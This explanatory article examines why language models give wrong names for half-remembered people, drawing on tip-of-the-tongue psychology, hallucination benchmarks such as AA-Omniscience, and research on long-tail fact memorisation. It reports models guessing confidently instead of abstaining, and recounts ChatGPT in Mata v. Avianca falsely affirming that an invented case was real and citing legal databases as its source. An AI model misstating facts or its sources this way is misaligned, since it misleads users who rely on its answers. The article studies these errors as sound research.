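# Why large language models fail on simple recall questions, such as identifying a half-remembered famous person

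## What a half-remembered question asks of a language model

A large language model is a computer program that answers questions by generating text, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. People often ask them to name a person, film or song they only half remember. In these tip-of-the-tongue questions, the asker has come across the thing before but can only describe it, often vaguely and partly wrongly. The model may confidently give a wrong name, which is a form of hallucination (a false statement presented as fact). This can happen even when the model can say a great deal about the right person once given the name.

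*Overview of the TREC 2025 Tip-of-the-Tongue Track* (Arguello, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example of a half-remembered question. TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, is a yearly set of contests for search systems, run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The asker begins "so this guy is an actor" and remembers seeing him lately in television commercials, "for casinos maybe", that had something to do with games and money. The asker also remembers him as "one of two men, on a talk show with several women", and is fairly sure that this is not the show with Whoopi Goldberg. The answer is Jerry O'Connell.

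An assessor at the institute wrote this description after recognising a face in a Wikipedia photograph but failing to recall the name. The assessor then saw the matching Wikipedia page and confirmed that it showed the right man. The 2025 test set has 622 queries, including 53 celebrity queries of this sort. Search systems from nine groups competed on the whole set, with very uneven results.

### What such questions contain

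The most useful clues in the query are that O'Connell is an actor and that he sat on a talk-show panel with one other man and several women. Both are correct. From October 2021 until the programme ended in December 2024, the panel of *The Talk* on CBS consisted of three women, O'Connell and Akbar Gbajabiamila, a former American football player. The remark about Goldberg rules out *The View*, a similar programme on ABC and the obvious wrong guess. The person asking hedges with "maybe" and "pretty sure".

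The asker remembers seeing him in casino commercials, but this is the doubtful part of the description. O'Connell appeared in commercials for a grocery brand from 2020 and later hosted a television version of the drawing game *Pictionary*. The asker may be remembering a real casino advertisement or blending an advertisement with a game show.

How common are such parts? Arguello, Ferguson and colleagues (2021), in *Tip of the Tongue Known-Item Retrieval*, took 1,000 requests from a website where people ask strangers to identify films, and labelled all 8,030 sentences by content. Some 37% of the sentences described a scene and 27% a physical object. Expressions of uncertainty appeared in 35%. About 10% described the setting in which the asker had watched the film, and 3% made a comparison, such as a character who looks like Brad Pitt. (The labels overlap, and these are shares of sentences,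 so the share of whole requests with at least one hedge is probably much higher.)

A human helper can use almost all of this. For example, if the asker saw the film in a film class, it was probably artistic or noteworthy. The conventional search engine the researchers tried could use descriptions of the film, but descriptions of the setting in which the asker saw it didn't improve its results.

Their labels do not cover exclusions as such, although askers often listed searches that had already failed, which a helper can use in the same way. The labels also do not cover false memories. Arguello and colleagues cite an earlier analysis by Hagen and colleagues of questions on Yahoo! Answers, which found incorrect information in 240 of 2,755, or about 9%. Most of those askers wanted to find a website again, so the rate for half-remembered people could be quite different. False memories matter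 because anyone who treats every clue as a strict condition will reject the right answer if one clue is wrong.

### The tip-of-the-tongue state in people

Brown and McNeill (1966), in *The "Tip of the Tongue" Phenomenon*, ran the first experiment on what people can recall about a word they half-remember. They read definitions of 49 rare words to 56 Harvard and Radcliffe students. If students couldn't think of a word but felt sure they knew it and were about to recall it, they were asked to write down whatever came to mind. Students reported this state 360 times, and in 233 of those cases the word turned out to be one the student knew. In those 233 cases, they guessed the first letter correctly 57% of the time and did equally well on the number of syllables. Students looking for "sampan", a flat-bottomed boat, came up with "Saipan" and "sarong", which sound similar, and "houseboat" and "junk",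 which are close in meaning.

Brown (1991), in *A Review of the Tip-of-the-Tongue Experience*, concluded that people have the experience about once a week, often over a proper name, and resolve it on the spot about half the time. Names are hard to recall partly because they carry so little meaning. People find it much harder to recall that a man's surname is Baker than that he is a baker, which psychologists call the Baker-baker paradox. The occupation brings to mind bread and ovens, while the surname only identifies one man. *Modulation of proper name recall by transcranial direct current stimulation*, a brain-stimulation study, gives this as the usual explanation for why people can forget someone's name but remember their profession.

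The figures on first letters have turned out to be weaker evidence. Cleary and Schwartz (2025), in *Introduction and History of Research on Tip-of-the-Tongue States*, point out that Brown and McNeill collected no guesses when students failed to recall a word but didn't feel it was on the tip of their tongue, so the 57% has no baseline. Koriat and Lieblich (1974) added that comparison and still found more partial information during tip-of-the-tongue states.

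Huebert, McNeely-White and Cleary (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Tip-of-the-Tongue States and Partial Recollective Experience*, then found that much of this apparent access is an illusion, because people in the state offer more fragments but hardly more accurate ones. Scientific American's *That Tip-of-the-Tongue Feeling May Be an Illusion* reports that first-letter guesses were right roughly 11% of the time with the feeling and 8% without it, yet people believed their guess was right 58% of the time with the feeling and 7% without it. The 11% is not directly comparable with Brown and McNeill's earlier 57%, because they scored only cases in which the student knew the word.

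The feeling still somewhat predicts whether people will recognise the answer. In earlier research, people who had it later picked the right answer from a list 55% of the time, against 42% for people who did not. But it also depends on things that have little to do with memory. Lee, Pournaghdali and Schwartz (2023), in *Image Clarity Affects Tip-of-the-Tongue Rates for Faces*, showed 429 people celebrity faces at three levels of sharpness. When people could not recall the name, sharper pictures made the feeling more common but did not change how often they later recognised the name.

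So the asker's confidence is a poor guide to which clues are correct. People also occasionally come up with wrong names themselves. *Tip of the Tongue Query Elicitation for Simulated Evaluation* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes the photograph procedure behind the O'Connell query and reports results from seven participants. The participants recognised 1,279 faces, of which they named 721 correctly and 95 wrongly. They could not name 462, almost five times as many as they named wrongly. They were also sometimes mistaken about whom they had recognised, and 59 of the 413 descriptions they wrote of people were about someone other than the person in the photograph.

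### How a model answers from memory

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are short strings of characters. A common word is usually one token, and an unusual surname may take several. Given the text so far, the model calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, usually by a random draw weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. This draw is called sampling, and it can produce different names when the same question is asked more than once.

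Suppose that O'Connell's name splits into the tokens "Jerry", "O'" and "Connell". The probability that the reply to a question *q* opens with his full name is then

P(Jerry O'Connell | *q*) = P(Jerry | *q*) × P(O' | *q*, Jerry) × P(Connell | *q*, Jerry O')

where the upright bar means "given". With invented values of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.99, the product is about 0.18. Nearly all the uncertainty sits in the first token. If the draw lands on "Drew" instead, "Carey" becomes a likely continuation, and the reply names a game-show host in just as fluent a sentence. Nothing in this procedure checks the finished name against the clues, unless the model generates further text that does so. Many current models do generate text for themselves before the final answer, which developers call thinking.

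The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers in its calculations. Large models have many billions of them, and developers set them in two stages. In pretraining, they run the model over an enormous collection of text and adjust the parameters to raise the probabilities of the tokens that actually came next. (Formally, they reduce the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the true next token.) A model that predicts articles about O'Connell well must have some information about him in its parameters, but a program can't look it up under his name as it could in a database.

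In post-training, developers train the model further on example conversations and on scores for its replies. This turns a program that continues text into one that answers questions. It also affects how often the model abstains, or declines to answer, for example by saying "I don't know".

A model with no search engine or documents to consult must answer from memory, using only what its parameters retain from training. Many chatbots can also search the web. The task is different when they do, because the text they read may contain candidate names.

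### Encoding, recall and recognition

A wrong name does not show whether the model lacked the fact or had it and failed to produce it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) set out to distinguish these cases in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. They count a fact as encoded if the model can reproduce it when given a context like the one it was learned in. Recall means answering a question without options or hints, and recognition means picking the right answer from a set of options. The researchers borrow "encoding" and "recall" from the study of human memory only as analogies. Their tests measure what a model outputs, not whether it has anything like the human feeling of remembering.

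Their facts come from Wikipedia. For example, a passage might report that Jerry O'Connell joined *The Talk* in 2021. To test encoding, a researcher gives the model the passage up to the programme's name and asks it to complete the sentence. In a second version, a question about the programme replaces the unfinished sentence. A direct question follows the order of the text, as in "Which talk show did Jerry O'Connell join in 2021?" A reverse question gives the later part of the fact and asks for the earlier part, as in "Which actor joined *The Talk* in 2021?" To test recognition, the researcher asks the question again with the right answer and three plausible wrong ones.

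Each model answers every question eight times. Its grade on a question is *c* / (*c* + *i*), where *c* is the number of correct responses and *i* the number of incorrect ones. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as encoded if the grade exceeds 0.5 on at least one of the two encoding tasks, and as known only if it exceeds 0.5 on all four ordinary questions, two direct and two reverse.

These tests measure behaviour, so they can err in both directions. A model might complete the passage by guessing well, which the researchers try to prevent by choosing facts that are hard to guess and switching thinking off. It might also hold a fact that neither encoding task brings out. For the sentence about *The Talk*, a model can pass the encoding test without ever producing O'Connell's name, because the passage already contains it, so a fact counted as "encoded" may not include the link to the name that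 the asker wants.

Developers need larger models or more training text to supply missing facts, but changes in post-training may help a model recall facts it has already stored.

### Two requests about the same man

The prompt "Tell me about Jerry O'Connell" includes the name, which is the most informative clue. Biographies usually start with the name and go on to the facts, so the model is continuing a familiar kind of text. It can also mention *Stand by Me*, *Jerry Maguire* or the television series *Sliders*, leave out whatever it has encoded poorly, and still give an answer that most readers would call good.

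"Who is this actor?" has one right answer, and the model has to produce it within a few tokens. Most of the clues, such as being an actor or appearing in television commercials, are weak because they fit many thousands of people. The strong clue depends on identifying a programme that the asker never names. A person would work out that the talk show with several women that isn't Goldberg's is *The Talk*, then recall the two men on it, then pick the one who acts. A model that answers without thinking first has to make all those connections by the time it picks the first token of the name.

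Calderon and colleagues give a cleaner example of the same asymmetry. A model may correctly answer that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, yet fail when asked which famous band played its first gig there. That question is precise and every detail in it is true, because the researchers discarded questions that were ambiguous or had more than one answer. The O'Connell query is also a reverse question for any text that starts from his name, but its wording is vague and it may contain a false clue, so a model that does well on clean reverse questions may still fail on it.

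### Four explanations for a wrong name

Researchers have four main explanations for why a model gives the wrong name, and more than one may apply to the same reply. First, the model may never have learned the fact, perhaps because it rarely appeared in the training text. Second, it may have learned to go from the name to the description but not from the description to the name. Third, it may choose a better-known name that fits some of the clues. Fourth, it may be unable to retrieve the answer and guess when it should say that it doesn't know.

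## How often models fail, and on which questions

The most accurate model now answers about four in five difficult factual questions correctly from memory. On the rest, it gives a wrong answer more than half the time instead of declining to answer. Both figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models.

### Wrong answers per hundred questions

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of the test, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. A program drafts the questions from authoritative sources, and they are meant to be so hard that only an expert would know the answer. The model must answer from memory and is told to answer only if it is confident, since abstaining is better than being wrong. Most people who ask a chatbot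 for a name give no such instruction, so models may well guess more often in everyday use.

A second model grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question, for example, asks for the heating value of coal coke, a fuel made from coal, to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8. The grader counts "25" as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect, and it counts a reply that the model isn't certain as not attempted. If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted questions, then

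accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

The hallucination rate leaves out every question the model got right, so it is how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one. Multiplying that rate by the share of questions the model failed to answer correctly gives how often a user gets a wrong answer across all questions.

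Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page gives the current results, for a revised version from October 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest effort setting, has the best accuracy (79%) and the best net score (67). The net score is accuracy minus the percentage of wrong answers, so the model gives about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the 21 questions it doesn't answer fully correctly, which is about 57%. A very accurate model can therefore have a high hallucination rate and still give few wrong answers.

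Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rate, at 4%, so they give at most about 4 wrong answers per 100 questions, whatever their accuracy. A model could get a low rate by declining nearly every question, which may be how the very small LFM3-1.7B comes third, with 8%. But Gemini 4 Carbon is strong in other respects, and narrowly beat Claude Opus 5.5 on benchmarks, according to *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026).

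Figures for older models show how much has changed in a year. The first four rows of the table are from 2026, and the rest are from the test's launch in November 2025. The last two columns are calculated from the others, and the last column excludes partially correct answers.

| Model | Test version | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Share of definite answers that were wrong |
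|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 79% | about 57% | 12 | 13% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | – | 4% | at most 4 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 67% | 73% | 24 | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 65% | 64% | 22 | 25% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 1 | 36% | 48% | 31 | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 39% | 64% | 39 | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 1 | 39% | 81% | 49 | 56% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1 | 16% | 26% | 22 | 58% |

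Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude 4.5 Haiku gave almost the same number of wrong answers, although their hallucination rates are 73% and 26%. Haiku abstained on far more questions, but it also answered far fewer correctly. The last column matters most to someone who has just received a name from a chatbot. A definite answer was right about three times in four from Fable 5.1, but less than half the time from Haiku.

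Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that only three of the 36 models tested at launch gave more correct answers than wrong ones. Fable 5.2 gives more than six correct answers for each wrong one. The improvement is probably larger than the table suggests, because the revised test dropped questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it.

More knowledge doesn't always mean fewer errors. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1, which attempted 93.4% of the questions, got slightly more right than Fable 5 but also got more wrong, so the net score didn't change. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved on both counts over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives it a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92%. Its accuracy also rose by four points, so the number of wrong answers must have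 fallen by roughly 45% or more.

Astra's hallucination rate was 4.2% in OpenAI's own tests, down from 12.2% (The Next Web, 2026). That is a twelfth of the Artificial Analysis figure for the same model. The rate fell in both tests, but a hallucination rate means little unless the reader knows how it was defined and which questions were asked.

### Which questions go wrong

In the launch results, Claude 4.1 Opus did best on law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 on business, and Grok 4 on health and science. Among models whose size is public, larger ones tended to be more accurate, but they weren't always more reliable. Artificial Analysis found that Llama 3.1 405B had a better net score than larger versions of Kimi K2 because it guessed less.

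SimpleQA Verified is closer to a quiz. Google researchers released it in 2025 as a corrected set of 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, an earlier OpenAI test. A typical SimpleQA question is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). The description is exact, but the name is little known. When Google launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it reported that the model scored 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified, compared with 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34.9% for GPT-5.1 and 29.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

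Those models are a year old, but they show that a model can know more and still be less cautious. On AA-Omniscience, *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro* reports hallucination rates of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro and 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini got far more of the quiz questions right but was also much more likely to guess when it didn't know the answer. Google's next generation reached 4%, so a high rate isn't inevitable for large models.

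Memorised questions probably don't explain models' results on AA-Omniscience. Artificial Analysis publishes some of the questions and keeps the rest private. Across 86 models, net scores on the public questions were on average within 0.2 points of scores on the private ones.

For this topic, the bigger problem is that the test excludes vague questions. Jackson and colleagues describe how the question-writing program drafted "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" and then flagged it as ambiguous. The revised question specifies a 2020 case from the Privy Council, a London court that hears appeals from some Commonwealth countries. Someone who half-remembered the case might well ask the first version. The researchers also avoided trivia, so the test has few questions about actors or television. Famous actors should be easier to name than obscure court cases, but a vague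 or partly false description makes any name harder to find. The published error rates therefore can't be assumed to apply to questions about half-remembered people.

### Tests with half-remembered descriptions

*Browsing Lost Unformed Recollections* (CH-Wang et al., 2025) introduced BLUR, a test of 573 tip-of-the-tongue questions. People scored about 98%, so the clues are good enough to lead to the answer. The best AI system of early 2025 scored about 56%.

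BLUR tests more than memory. Some questions involve images or several languages, and a system needs to search and use other tools to do well, so it can fail by misreading a picture or searching badly even if its parameters contain the name. The systems tested are also old. The best accuracy on AA-Omniscience has about doubled since November 2025, so current models would probably do considerably better on BLUR.

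Even in early 2025, the best system solved more than half of these questions. A conventional search engine mostly matches words in a query to words on a page, and someone who half-remembers a name may have few of the right words. A language model can supply words that the query lacks, such as the title of O'Connell's talk show. This is why people bring such questions to chatbots, and why a chatbot may succeed after several searches have failed.

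A model with access to a search engine still needs stored knowledge to choose what to search for. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a user who asks about "MCP", meaning the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software. A model that hasn't learned the term may search for "Multi Client Persistence". Similarly, a model that has settled on the wrong actor may search for his name and find plenty of pages about him.

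### What the wrong answers look like

Some wrong answers name a real person who fits part of the description and is better known than the right one. For the O'Connell query, Drew Carey would be a tempting answer. He is an actor, and he has hosted *The Price Is Right*, a game show with cash and prizes, since 2007. He fits the clue about games and money but not the one about the talk-show panel. Such an answer is hard for the asker to dismiss, since the asker is unsure which clues are right. (Why fame has this effect is the subject of the third explanation.)

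In other cases the model produces a name or title that doesn't exist. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked three popular chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. None gave the right title or year. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", a believable title for a computer scientist's thesis. Bogers and colleagues (2025) gave four models forum requests for half-remembered books, games and films, and counted the invented answers. An invented film title is easier to catch than the name of a real but wrong actor, because a search for the title will find nothing.

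A model may also change its answer from one attempt to the next. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. Differing answers are a useful warning because at most one can be right, but matching answers are weaker evidence of accuracy, since a model can make the same mistake every time.

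Newer models still have some of this inconsistency, even on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. The highest consistency score was 92.4% (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*). Most of the errors came from misreading images, so the test doesn't directly measure how often models fail to recall names from memory.

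AA-Omniscience can't fill that gap, because Artificial Analysis puts each question to a model only once, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. When Jackson and colleagues repeated the test ten times with a sample of models, the overall scores barely changed. But answers to individual questions may still have varied between runs, since a change from right to wrong on one question could be offset by a change from wrong to right on another.

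Finally, a model may repeat a wrong answer when the user questions it. The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit in New York in which a lawyer used ChatGPT to look for earlier rulings that supported his client. It supplied several that didn't exist. When he asked whether one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, was real, ChatGPT said it was. When he asked for its source, it said the case was in the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. The court fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 in June 2023. ChatGPT was an early chatbot then, and the lawyer expressed doubt without offering a correction. Still, asking "are you sure?" was a poor check because the second reply came from the same parameters as the first, and ChatGPT had not looked anything up.

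### When a product refuses to name someone

A chatbot may also give no name because its developer doesn't want it to identify people. This is most common with photographs. According to OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4V, a model that accepts images, the model refused more than 98% of requests to identify a person. OpenAI had deliberately reduced its accuracy on such requests to 0%, mainly to protect privacy. A test that counted only correct names would make the model look incapable of recognising anyone.

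A refusal can be hard to tell from a real failure. In 2024 Anthropic published the standing instructions for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which told the model to respond as if it were "completely face blind" and to describe photographs without naming anyone in them or implying that it recognised them. If the user supplied a name, the model could discuss that person without confirming that they were the one in the picture. A user who uploaded a photograph of Jerry O'Connell would have got no name, and then a full account of his career after typing the name in. That looks like a failure of recall, but it would have happened even if the model could recognise him. Asking the same question with a written description instead of a photograph avoids this rule, so it is a fairer test of what the model can recall.

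## Explanation one: the fact was never learned

The simplest explanation for a wrong name is that the model never learned the right fact during training. Some facts appear on thousands of web pages and others on only one or two, and a model may retain nothing about a fact that appears only once in its training data. Rewording the question won't help if the model never learned the fact.

### Counting the relevant documents

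*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) compared models' accuracy on quiz questions with the number of training documents relevant to each question. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", the researchers counted the documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. To find such documents, they first used a program to tag the people, places and things in 2.1 terabytes of text.

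The document counts are noisy. When the researchers read one matching document for each of 300 questions, 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. Accuracy still rose sharply with the number of matching documents. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 matching documents, and over 55% when there were around 10,000.

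To check whether questions about rare facts are simply harder, the researchers tested how well people answered questions with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, where the models did worst. This suggests that the questions about rare facts aren't harder in themselves, but it doesn't prove it, because the people could read the answer and the models had to remember it.

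A retraining experiment gives better evidence that accuracy depends on the documents themselves. Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters, then retrained it from scratch after deleting every document relevant to a sample of questions, about 30% of the training text. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It hardly changed on questions that had few, which the model mostly got wrong anyway. The second model also had 30% fewer training steps, but this made it only slightly worse overall.

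When the subject of a question and its answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents that mentioned just one of them did not predict accuracy. So a model may not know a particular fact about a half-remembered person, even if that person is famous. Jerry O'Connell appears on a great many web pages, but a model can learn that he was on *The Talk* only from pages that connect the two.

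### Popularity as a substitute for counting

When a company keeps a model's training text secret, nobody outside the company can count the documents. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, instead used Wikipedia page views to measure popularity. They drew facts at random from Wikidata, a public database, and turned them into about 14,000 questions called PopQA. The questions cover 16 kinds of relationship, such as a film's director or a person's occupation. Each question's score is the popularity of whatever it names, so a question about who directed a film gets the film's popularity.

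The best of the ten models tested, a version of GPT-3, answered 35% of all the questions correctly but only 19% of the 4,000 least popular. Two much smaller models, with 6 and 20 billion parameters, scored 15% and 16% on those 4,000. Some of the correct answers were probably guesses. A model can often infer someone's nationality from their name, and "red" is a reasonable guess for the colour of something. Accuracy was strongly linked to popularity for questions about directors, authors and occupations, which are hard to guess, but only weakly for questions about countries.

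Page views seem to be a reasonable substitute. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) compares them with the average log-probability a model assigns to a name's tokens when no question is attached. Across 22 models, the rank correlation averaged 0.70 and ranged from 0.51 to 0.85. Models therefore tend to assign higher probabilities to names that people look up often, though the match is far from perfect.

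The two 2022 studies disagreed about larger models. Mallen and colleagues found that extra size helped mainly with popular subjects. Kandpal and colleagues found steady gains on rare facts too, but slow ones. They extended BLOOM's trend line and estimated that a model would need more than a quintillion (10<sup>18</sup>) parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. (Their introduction gives a quadrillion, a thousand times less, for "competitive" accuracy.)

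### How much a model can store

A model has a finite number of parameters, so it can store only a limited number of facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this limit with invented people, because nobody can say how much information a real training set contains. Each person had a name, a birth date, a birth city, a university, a subject of study and an employer, nearly all chosen at random. A program then generated biographies from these details in many different wordings.

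Because the details are chosen at random, their information is easy to count in bits. A choice between two equally likely options carries one bit, so a choice of one city out of 200 carries log<sub>2</sub> 200, or about 7.6 bits. The details total about 47.6 bits per person, not counting the name.

After training, the researchers looked at the probability the model gave to each correct detail. If the model still has *u* bits of uncertainty per person, it has learned 47.6 − *u*. With *N* people and *P* parameters, and again leaving out the names, the amount stored is

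bits per parameter = *N* × (47.6 − *u*) / *P*

The full formula adds the information in the names. The best models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and none stored more than 2.3. This held for models from 1 million to 500 million parameters, regardless of shape. At 2 bits per parameter, storing the details alone for 10 million of these people takes about 240 million parameters.

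Storage fell to about 1 bit per parameter when each fact appeared only 100 times in training. In one test, adding seven tokens of junk for every useful one cut the useful knowledge the model stored by a factor of 20 for facts that appeared 100 times, but only by a factor of 1.3 for facts that appeared 1,000 times. Much of the web is junk by this standard, so a model may be unlikely to learn a rare fact from it. Marking the useful passages, much as a web address marks a page as coming from Wikipedia, reduced the drop from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2.

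Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could store more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters could store about 42 billion of their invented biographies, or roughly five for every living person. Real models must also store grammar, computer code and much else, and the experiments used small models and artificial text. Even so, a large model very likely has room for a well-known actor. How often each fact appears in training seems to be a more serious constraint than capacity.

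### The order in which a model learns facts

*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) followed a small model as it trained on similar invented biographies. At first the model learned only general patterns, such as how often each university appears, and it predicted as well as is possible from these frequencies alone. Its performance then stopped improving for a while before it began to connect particular people with their own birthplaces and employers.

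During the plateau, the model was learning to use the name earlier in the text, which it needs to predict a fact such as the person's employer. It does this through a part of the network called attention. The researchers tested this explanation by training a new model with attention patterns copied from one that had already passed the plateau, and the new model had no plateau.

The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people to learn about. It was shorter when a few people appeared much more often than the rest, as celebrities do, presumably because the model could learn from them how names and facts go together. But this unevenness also slowed learning about everyone else, because they took up less of the text.

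This order helps explain why wrong answers sound so plausible. A model that has learned the general patterns but not the individual can still give an answer of the right kind, such as a real university or a typical game-show host. Zucchet and colleagues also tested their model on people who weren't in its training text. It began to give confident wrong details about them at the same time as it began to learn about the people who were, though it was less confident about the people it hadn't seen.

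Later training didn't easily fill the gaps. When the researchers trained the finished model on new people, it quickly lost much of what it had learned about the old ones and at first learned little about the new ones. Mixing in some of the original biographies only partly prevented this.

### Why a base model must get some rare facts wrong

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that calibrated base models will make some errors on rare facts, however large they are. A base model has been through pretraining but not post-training. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match real frequencies, just as it should rain on 30% of the days when a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration because correcting probabilities that are consistently too high or too low improves text prediction.

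The argument starts with the singleton rate, which is the share of statements in the training text whose fact appears only once. If the text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthday is stated only once, the singleton rate is 20%.

If we remove one of the 1,000 statements at random, there is a 20% chance that its birthday doesn't appear in the other 999. The removed statement stands in for the next one somebody writes, so about 20% of new birthday statements should concern a birthday missing from the training text. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate, which uses the facts seen once to estimate how much has not been seen.

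If 20% of real birthday statements are absent from the training text, about 20% of the statements a calibrated model generates must also be absent from it. The model cannot distinguish the true unseen statements from the false ones. Each person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones, so nearly all of the unseen statements it generates will be false, and the model will be wrong about 20% of the time.

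Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extended the proof to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". With at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*w* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

where *s* is the singleton rate, *w* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, *N* is the number of training examples and *δ* measures how far the model is from being calibrated. Take *s* = 0.20, *w* = 364, a billion examples and perfect calibration. The corrections are then about 0.0055 and 0.0050, so the model must be wrong at least 19% of the time. The newer version makes a real difference here. In the 2023 formula, the correction for the number of wrong answers would be 300/364, or about 0.82, which is larger than the singleton rate itself and leaves no guarantee at all.

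The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The facts are arbitrary, so that no pattern in the text would let a model work out a missing one.
- The training examples are true and independent of each other, and their source doesn't change over time.
- People ask about each fact as often as the training text mentions it.
- Each answer can take only one form, such as a date in a fixed format.

Relaxing some of these would probably make things worse. Real training text contains errors, for example, and users may ask about obscure people more often than the web mentions them. Calibration is different, because developers can give it up. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise says "I don't know" never gives a wrong answer. Post-training can move a model in that direction, so the bound doesn't apply to finished chatbots. (Why they still guess is a matter for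 the fourth explanation.)

The bound also doesn't explain errors on facts that appear many times. Kalai and Vempala make this point about the titles of books and articles, which usually appear in several places. They suggest that models invent titles for some other reason, perhaps limited capacity. The same reasoning applies to facts about a well-known actor's career.

### Rare facts in the tests of 2026

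In recent tests, models still do worse on obscure subjects. In their research review, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) conclude that failures on rare knowledge have persisted even as larger models improved on average.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 201 models on 1,400 questions grouped into seven levels of obscurity. Leading models answered nearly all of the easiest questions correctly. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 67% on the second-hardest level, while the best scores on the hardest level were about 22% to 28%, including some lucky guesses. Among 93 open models, a tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, although models of a given size have improved quickly at reasoning. We would expect this if facts take up space in a model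 that better training methods can't reduce.

But part of this result comes from Li's design. Li sorted the questions by which of six reference models, from very small to very large, could answer them. If a smaller reference model got a question right and a larger one got it wrong, Li dropped the question as probably ambiguous. Some of those questions may have been clear, and the larger model may have stored the fact but failed to produce it. Li also gives no credit for "I don't know", which lowers the scores of models that decline to guess.

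Li's results also suggest that the forecast of a quintillion parameters was far too pessimistic. Li estimates, very roughly, that GPT-5.5 has as much factual knowledge as an open model with about 5 trillion parameters. Li's questions differ from Kandpal and colleagues', so the comparison is loose. But many developers now train on tens of trillions of tokens, up from hundreds of billions in 2022, and each rare fact appears more often in a larger training set.

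In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) gave 20 models the titles of Wikipedia articles and asked them to list every fact they could about each subject. They checked the answers against Wikipedia and up to 20 web pages per subject. No model produced more than 35% of the facts in these sources (a measure of coverage, which the researchers call recall), although the sources supported 93% of one model's statements (its precision).

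In a separate test, they sorted subjects by the number of statements about them in Wikidata, as a measure of popularity.

| Model | Coverage, least popular | Coverage, middle | Coverage, most popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 24% | 29% | 39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 26% | 28% | 36% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8% | 6% | 8% |

The two stronger models clearly did better on more popular subjects, but they left out most of the facts even for the best-documented 5%. Some of these omissions are weak evidence that a model never learned the fact, since a person asked for everything they know about an actor would leave things out too.

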